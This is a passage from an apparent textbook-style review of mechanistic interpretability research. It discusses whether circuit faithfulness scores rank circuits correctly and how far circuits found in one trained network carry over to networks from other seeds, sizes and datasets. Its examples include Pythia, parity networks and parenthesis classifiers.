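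They tested whether the usual faithfulness score can be used to pick the better of two circuits. They made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of the known circuit's parts for others. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full network's, with all activations outside the circuit replaced. Then they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the network less often than the other circuit did.

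When the replacement activations came from other real inputs, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of alternatives in the InterpBench networks, depending on the task. These mistakes were usually minor, with a median loss of half a percentage point in agreement. With zero ablation, the score misranked between 8.4% and 70.2% of pairs, and the median loss was 13.7 points. In one network, it ranked altered circuits above the built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though the altered circuits agreed with the network 61 points less often on average. As with zeroing detectors in the digit classifier, but on a larger scale, the remaining parts received inputs they would not normally get.

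To test that explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the activations outside the circuits to their normal values. In 96 cases, they found a set of restorations that corrected the ranking on both the inputs used in the search and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. However, they tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so the success rate would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

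Their standard for the "better" circuit also depends on replacing everything outside the circuit, though always with activations from real inputs, and it measures only whether the final answers agree. A circuit could therefore do well without using the built-in mechanism. In several InterpBench networks, automatically discovered circuits agreed with the full network slightly more often than the built-in circuit did, so agreement alone would favour them over the known mechanism.

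## What carries over from one trained model to another

Even a perfectly measured patch effect describes only one set of weights. Kalnāre and colleagues traced a single speaker network, and a copy retrained from another seed might reach the same accuracy using different heads. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the particular classifier they use works. It does matter for a claim about how transformers recognise speakers, because that claim covers a whole population of networks and the study sampled only one.

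Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. Trott argues that interpretability researchers mostly want claims about populations of instances, but have no clear principles for saying which instances a finding covers. One objection is that generalising may soon be unnecessary because automated tools will analyse every new network from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the resulting circuits resemble each other.

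### Five ways to be the same

Two networks can't share a circuit in the sense of using the same head numbers. If we exchange two heads in one layer of a standard transformer, along with all their weights, the output stays the same, so head 6 in one speaker network has no special relation to head 6 in another. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits can correspond, which the classifiers in earlier examples can illustrate:

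- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are. Two digit classifiers would match if each had a group of neurons whose removal affected only images that resemble the handwritten 1.
- Position: the components sit at a similar depth. Two speaker networks would match if patching the first transformer layer had the largest effect in both.
- Development: the components appear at a similar point in training. Two modular-addition networks would match if their key frequencies emerged after a similar number of passes over the data.
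- Relations: the components connect to others in the same way. Two parenthesis checkers would match if, in both, an early head computed proportions and a later head collected the results of the horizon test.
- Weight geometry, which Trott calls "configurational": the weights or activations form the same shape. Two modular-addition networks would match if both placed the numbers on a circle, whatever the frequency.

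Networks can match in one respect and differ in another. For instance, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. Trott considers function the only respect in which two circuits probably must match to be called the same. Matches in other respects add confidence that they are the same, or show which features of a circuit training constrains.

### Same time, different layers

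Trott tested two of these respects, development and position, on Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training and with several training runs per size. The test covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It looked for previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head pays from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

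score = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

In models of every size, the highest-scoring head began to stand out around step 1,000 of 143,000, after the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, this happened slightly earlier and the scores rose higher. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score.

The layer in which these heads formed varied more. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the heads' relative depth was only loosely consistent across model sizes.

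The agreement on timing is real, but the measurement is somewhat coarse. Pythia has no saved copies between steps 512 and 1,000, so a difference of hundreds of steps between two seeds could go undetected. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the score curves of two seeds of the same size, and 0.95 between those of models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures add little evidence.

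Trott defined the heads by where they attend and did not test what they do, so it remains open whether they have the same function in different models. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help two Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Ablating the heads they found made the models worse at this, especially the smaller one. But in those phrases the helpful word always comes immediately before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would also qualify. When they put other words in between or changed the helpful word's part of speech, the smaller model's heads proved fragile, while several heads in the larger model still attended to the right word. Heads in two models can therefore pass the same test on one set of sentences without having the same function.

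### One head in one run, five in another

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched heads in ten training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 144 heads. The runs differ only in their seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. For the John-and-Mary task, the researchers paired each prompt with a second one that repeats the other name, which changes the right answer. They recorded the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of the second prompt and copied them into the model as it processed the first. A set is sufficient if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

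| Smallest sufficient set | Runs | Accuracy on the task | Success of best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 | 97.9% to 99.1% | 97.8% to 99.4% |
| 2 heads | 4 | 96.0% to 98.9% | 61.4% to 88.9% |
| 3 heads | 3 | 90.6% to 98.6% | 23.6% to 75.4% |
| 5 heads | 1 | 97.0% | 28.9% |

Every run is at least 90.6% accurate, but the success rate of the best single head ranges from 23.6% to 99.4%. The runs at the two extremes differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point. Set sizes of up to three heads are exact minimums, because the researchers tested every head and, where necessary, every pair. The five-head set is the smallest their search found, so three or four heads might also be enough in that run.

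Some of the variation comes from the 90% cut-off. With a cut-off of 85%, one head would suffice in four runs instead of two. The gap between 99.4% and 23.6% doesn't depend on any cut-off, but it doesn't show that one run has a smaller circuit than the other. Denoising may find only a cross-section of a circuit, so the single head might depend on a dozen earlier ones.

The end of training is also an arbitrary moment for a comparison. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set they found changed size twelve times. Someone who stopped this run earlier could have reported a one-head mechanism, whereas the final one had five heads. Nine of the ten runs are also among those in which Trott found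 such regular timing, so a regular start for one kind of head doesn't imply that later circuits settle into a common form.

Other properties carried over better. Choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject took two to four heads in every run, as did choosing "she" or "he". Judging by the search, continuing a repeated sequence of random words took at least twelve in every run. The last task used many more heads than the other two in all ten runs, though the exact number varied.

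The same study includes 30 small recurrent classifiers, each with six hidden units, that read a string of bits one at a time and output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 are 100% accurate. To test a set of units, the researchers let the network read three bits, replaced those units' values with the values produced by a different three bits, and then fed in three more. For example, if the first three bits are 110, the replacement values come from 100 and the last three bits are 010, the network should now output "even" instead of "odd". Two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers tested all 64 possible sets of units, so an incomplete search can't explain these differences.

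### Two rules that fit the same strings

The 30 parity networks differ inside but give the same answers on every possible input. Most classifiers will meet inputs unlike their training data, where a different mechanism may also mean a different answer. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, studied this with small transformers trained on parenthesis strings that fit two rules. The same team reported a larger version, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

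Under the equal-count rule, a string is balanced if it has as many open parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber open ones. The training data contain only strings on which the two rules agree. A third rule, based only on the first symbol, fails on many training strings but mattered on new ones.

| String | In training data? | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol |
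|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | balanced | balanced | balanced |
| `()))` | yes | unbalanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| `())(` | no | balanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| `)(()` | no | balanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They trained 15 networks for each combination, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the last two in the table.

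The networks classified the new strings very differently. Sixty-six labelled every new string balanced, as the equal-count rule requires, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of them unbalanced. Two-layer networks mostly tended towards the nesting rule, while three-layer networks varied most. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift the share of strings labelled unbalanced by more than 90 percentage points.

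Eighteen one-layer networks classified new strings by their first symbol, though they could not have been using that rule on familiar strings. Many other one-layer networks seem to pass through a similar stage during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learn to suppress it only on the kind of string they train on. This explanation fits the fact that all 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs.

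The researchers conclude that networks adopt distinct rules instead of spreading evenly between them. The clusters support this, but only three of the 270 networks applied the nesting rule without exception, so for most of the others "nesting" describes a strong tendency.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Kaufmann, Li and their colleagues argue that a researcher can often predict which rule a network will follow without intervening on it. They looked at each head's attention from the final token, where the network gives its answer. In some heads, this attention differs between positions where closing parentheses outnumber open ones and all other positions. A network with such a head has represented something that only the nesting rule needs, even though counting would have been enough for its training data.

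Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% classified most of the new strings as unbalanced. Of all the networks that did this, 68% had such a head. The 96% figure is easier to reach than it seems, because most two-layer networks tend towards nesting anyway. A fairer measure is how often the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, where guessing would score 50%.

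| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 85% | 73% |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

Knowing a model's settings is more useful than examining its internals when researchers have already tried those settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings give almost no useful information, but the heads still do.

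The heads need not cause the behaviour they predict. To test this, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, leaving the other weights unchanged. In networks with heads that always favour the offending positions, this weakened nesting, as expected. A more common kind of head favours the offending positions only if the string also ends on one. Networks with this kind followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation. Li and colleagues compare the predictive use of such heads to genetics, where red hair can be linked to a person's response to painkillers without causing it.

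The surprising half of this result may have a simpler explanation. Under the nesting rule, the right answer to every new string is "unbalanced", so any ablation that shifts a network towards that answer appears to improve nesting. A large shift is unlikely, because accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but a small one might change the answers to new strings without changing the answers to familiar ones. Measuring how far the ablation moves the logit difference on familiar balanced strings would help distinguish the two explanations.

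Whichever explanation is right, causal tracing on familiar strings alone can mislead. The effects of ablating these heads on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with the effects on new ones, so an experimenter who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

To predict a network's behaviour from its attention, the researchers needed a list of candidate rules to know what pattern to look for, and many networks with known behaviour to confirm that the pattern is informative. Nobody has such a list for speaker recognition.

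### How many networks are enough?

Suppose a researcher trains n networks from different seeds and finds the same mechanism in all of them. Let q be the share of all networks trained this way that lack it. The chance that n independent networks all have it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Networks, all with the mechanism | Share that may still lack it |
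|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Finding a mechanism in one trained network shows little about how common it is among retrained networks. Even if 95% of retrained networks lacked the mechanism, about one in 20 researchers who each trained a single network would find it. If ten retrained networks are tested and all have the mechanism, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of networks that lack it is 26%. A single exception among the ten raises that bound to 39%.

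The formula assumes that the researcher fixed the claim before looking at the networks used to test it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the Clock on one network and then found it in four more. Only those four count as tests, so the bound is 53%, not the 45% that five would give. The formula also assumes that the test never finds a mechanism that isn't there, which is optimistic because many explanations can pass the usual checks.

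The formula also works only if the networks are independent. The 15 parenthesis classifiers in each setting share five sets of starting weights. If all 15 learned the same rule, the formula would give a bound of 18%. But if the starting weights alone determined the rule, the 15 networks would provide no more information than five, and the bound would be 45%.

q refers only to networks trained in the same way, however large n is. All 60 of the one-layer parenthesis classifiers trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, which puts the bound at about 5%. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 followed the first symbol instead. A similar example from He and colleagues uses five networks the size of GPT-2 small, trained from different seeds. On the John-and-Mary task, each has exactly one sufficient pair of heads, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has nearly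 the same design but was trained with a different recipe. It has no sufficient pair, and its smallest sufficient set has three heads.

Training data can matter just as much, as the contrast between the two toxicity datasets suggested. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this on the ambiguous parenthesis task. They estimated how much giving each training string extra weight would change the complexity of a nesting solution and of an equal-count solution. They measured complexity by how tightly the data constrain the network's parameters, since theory predicts that training favours the less constrained of two solutions that fit equally well. They then added strings of the most influential kinds and trained 100 three-layer networks on each dataset.

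| Training data | New strings called unbalanced, on average |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings added | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings added | 49.7% |

An "almost nested" string would be balanced except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. Adding such strings made all 100 networks learn the equal-count rule. The equal-count and nesting rules both label every added string as unbalanced, so the extra data gave no direct evidence about which rule was intended. Adding "almost equal" strings, whose counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, moved more networks towards nesting. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to make counting more complex, but the strings instead made both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting.

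A hundred matching networks would normally put the bound at 3%. These came from ten seeds and ten orderings of the data, so the true bound is probably looser, and it covers only networks trained on that dataset. To support a claim about parenthesis classifiers in general, a researcher would have to draw architectures and datasets at random as well as seeds, and n would be the number of those draws. It isn't clear what population to draw them from. Trott points out that the models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests and are not a representative sample of the models that someone could train.
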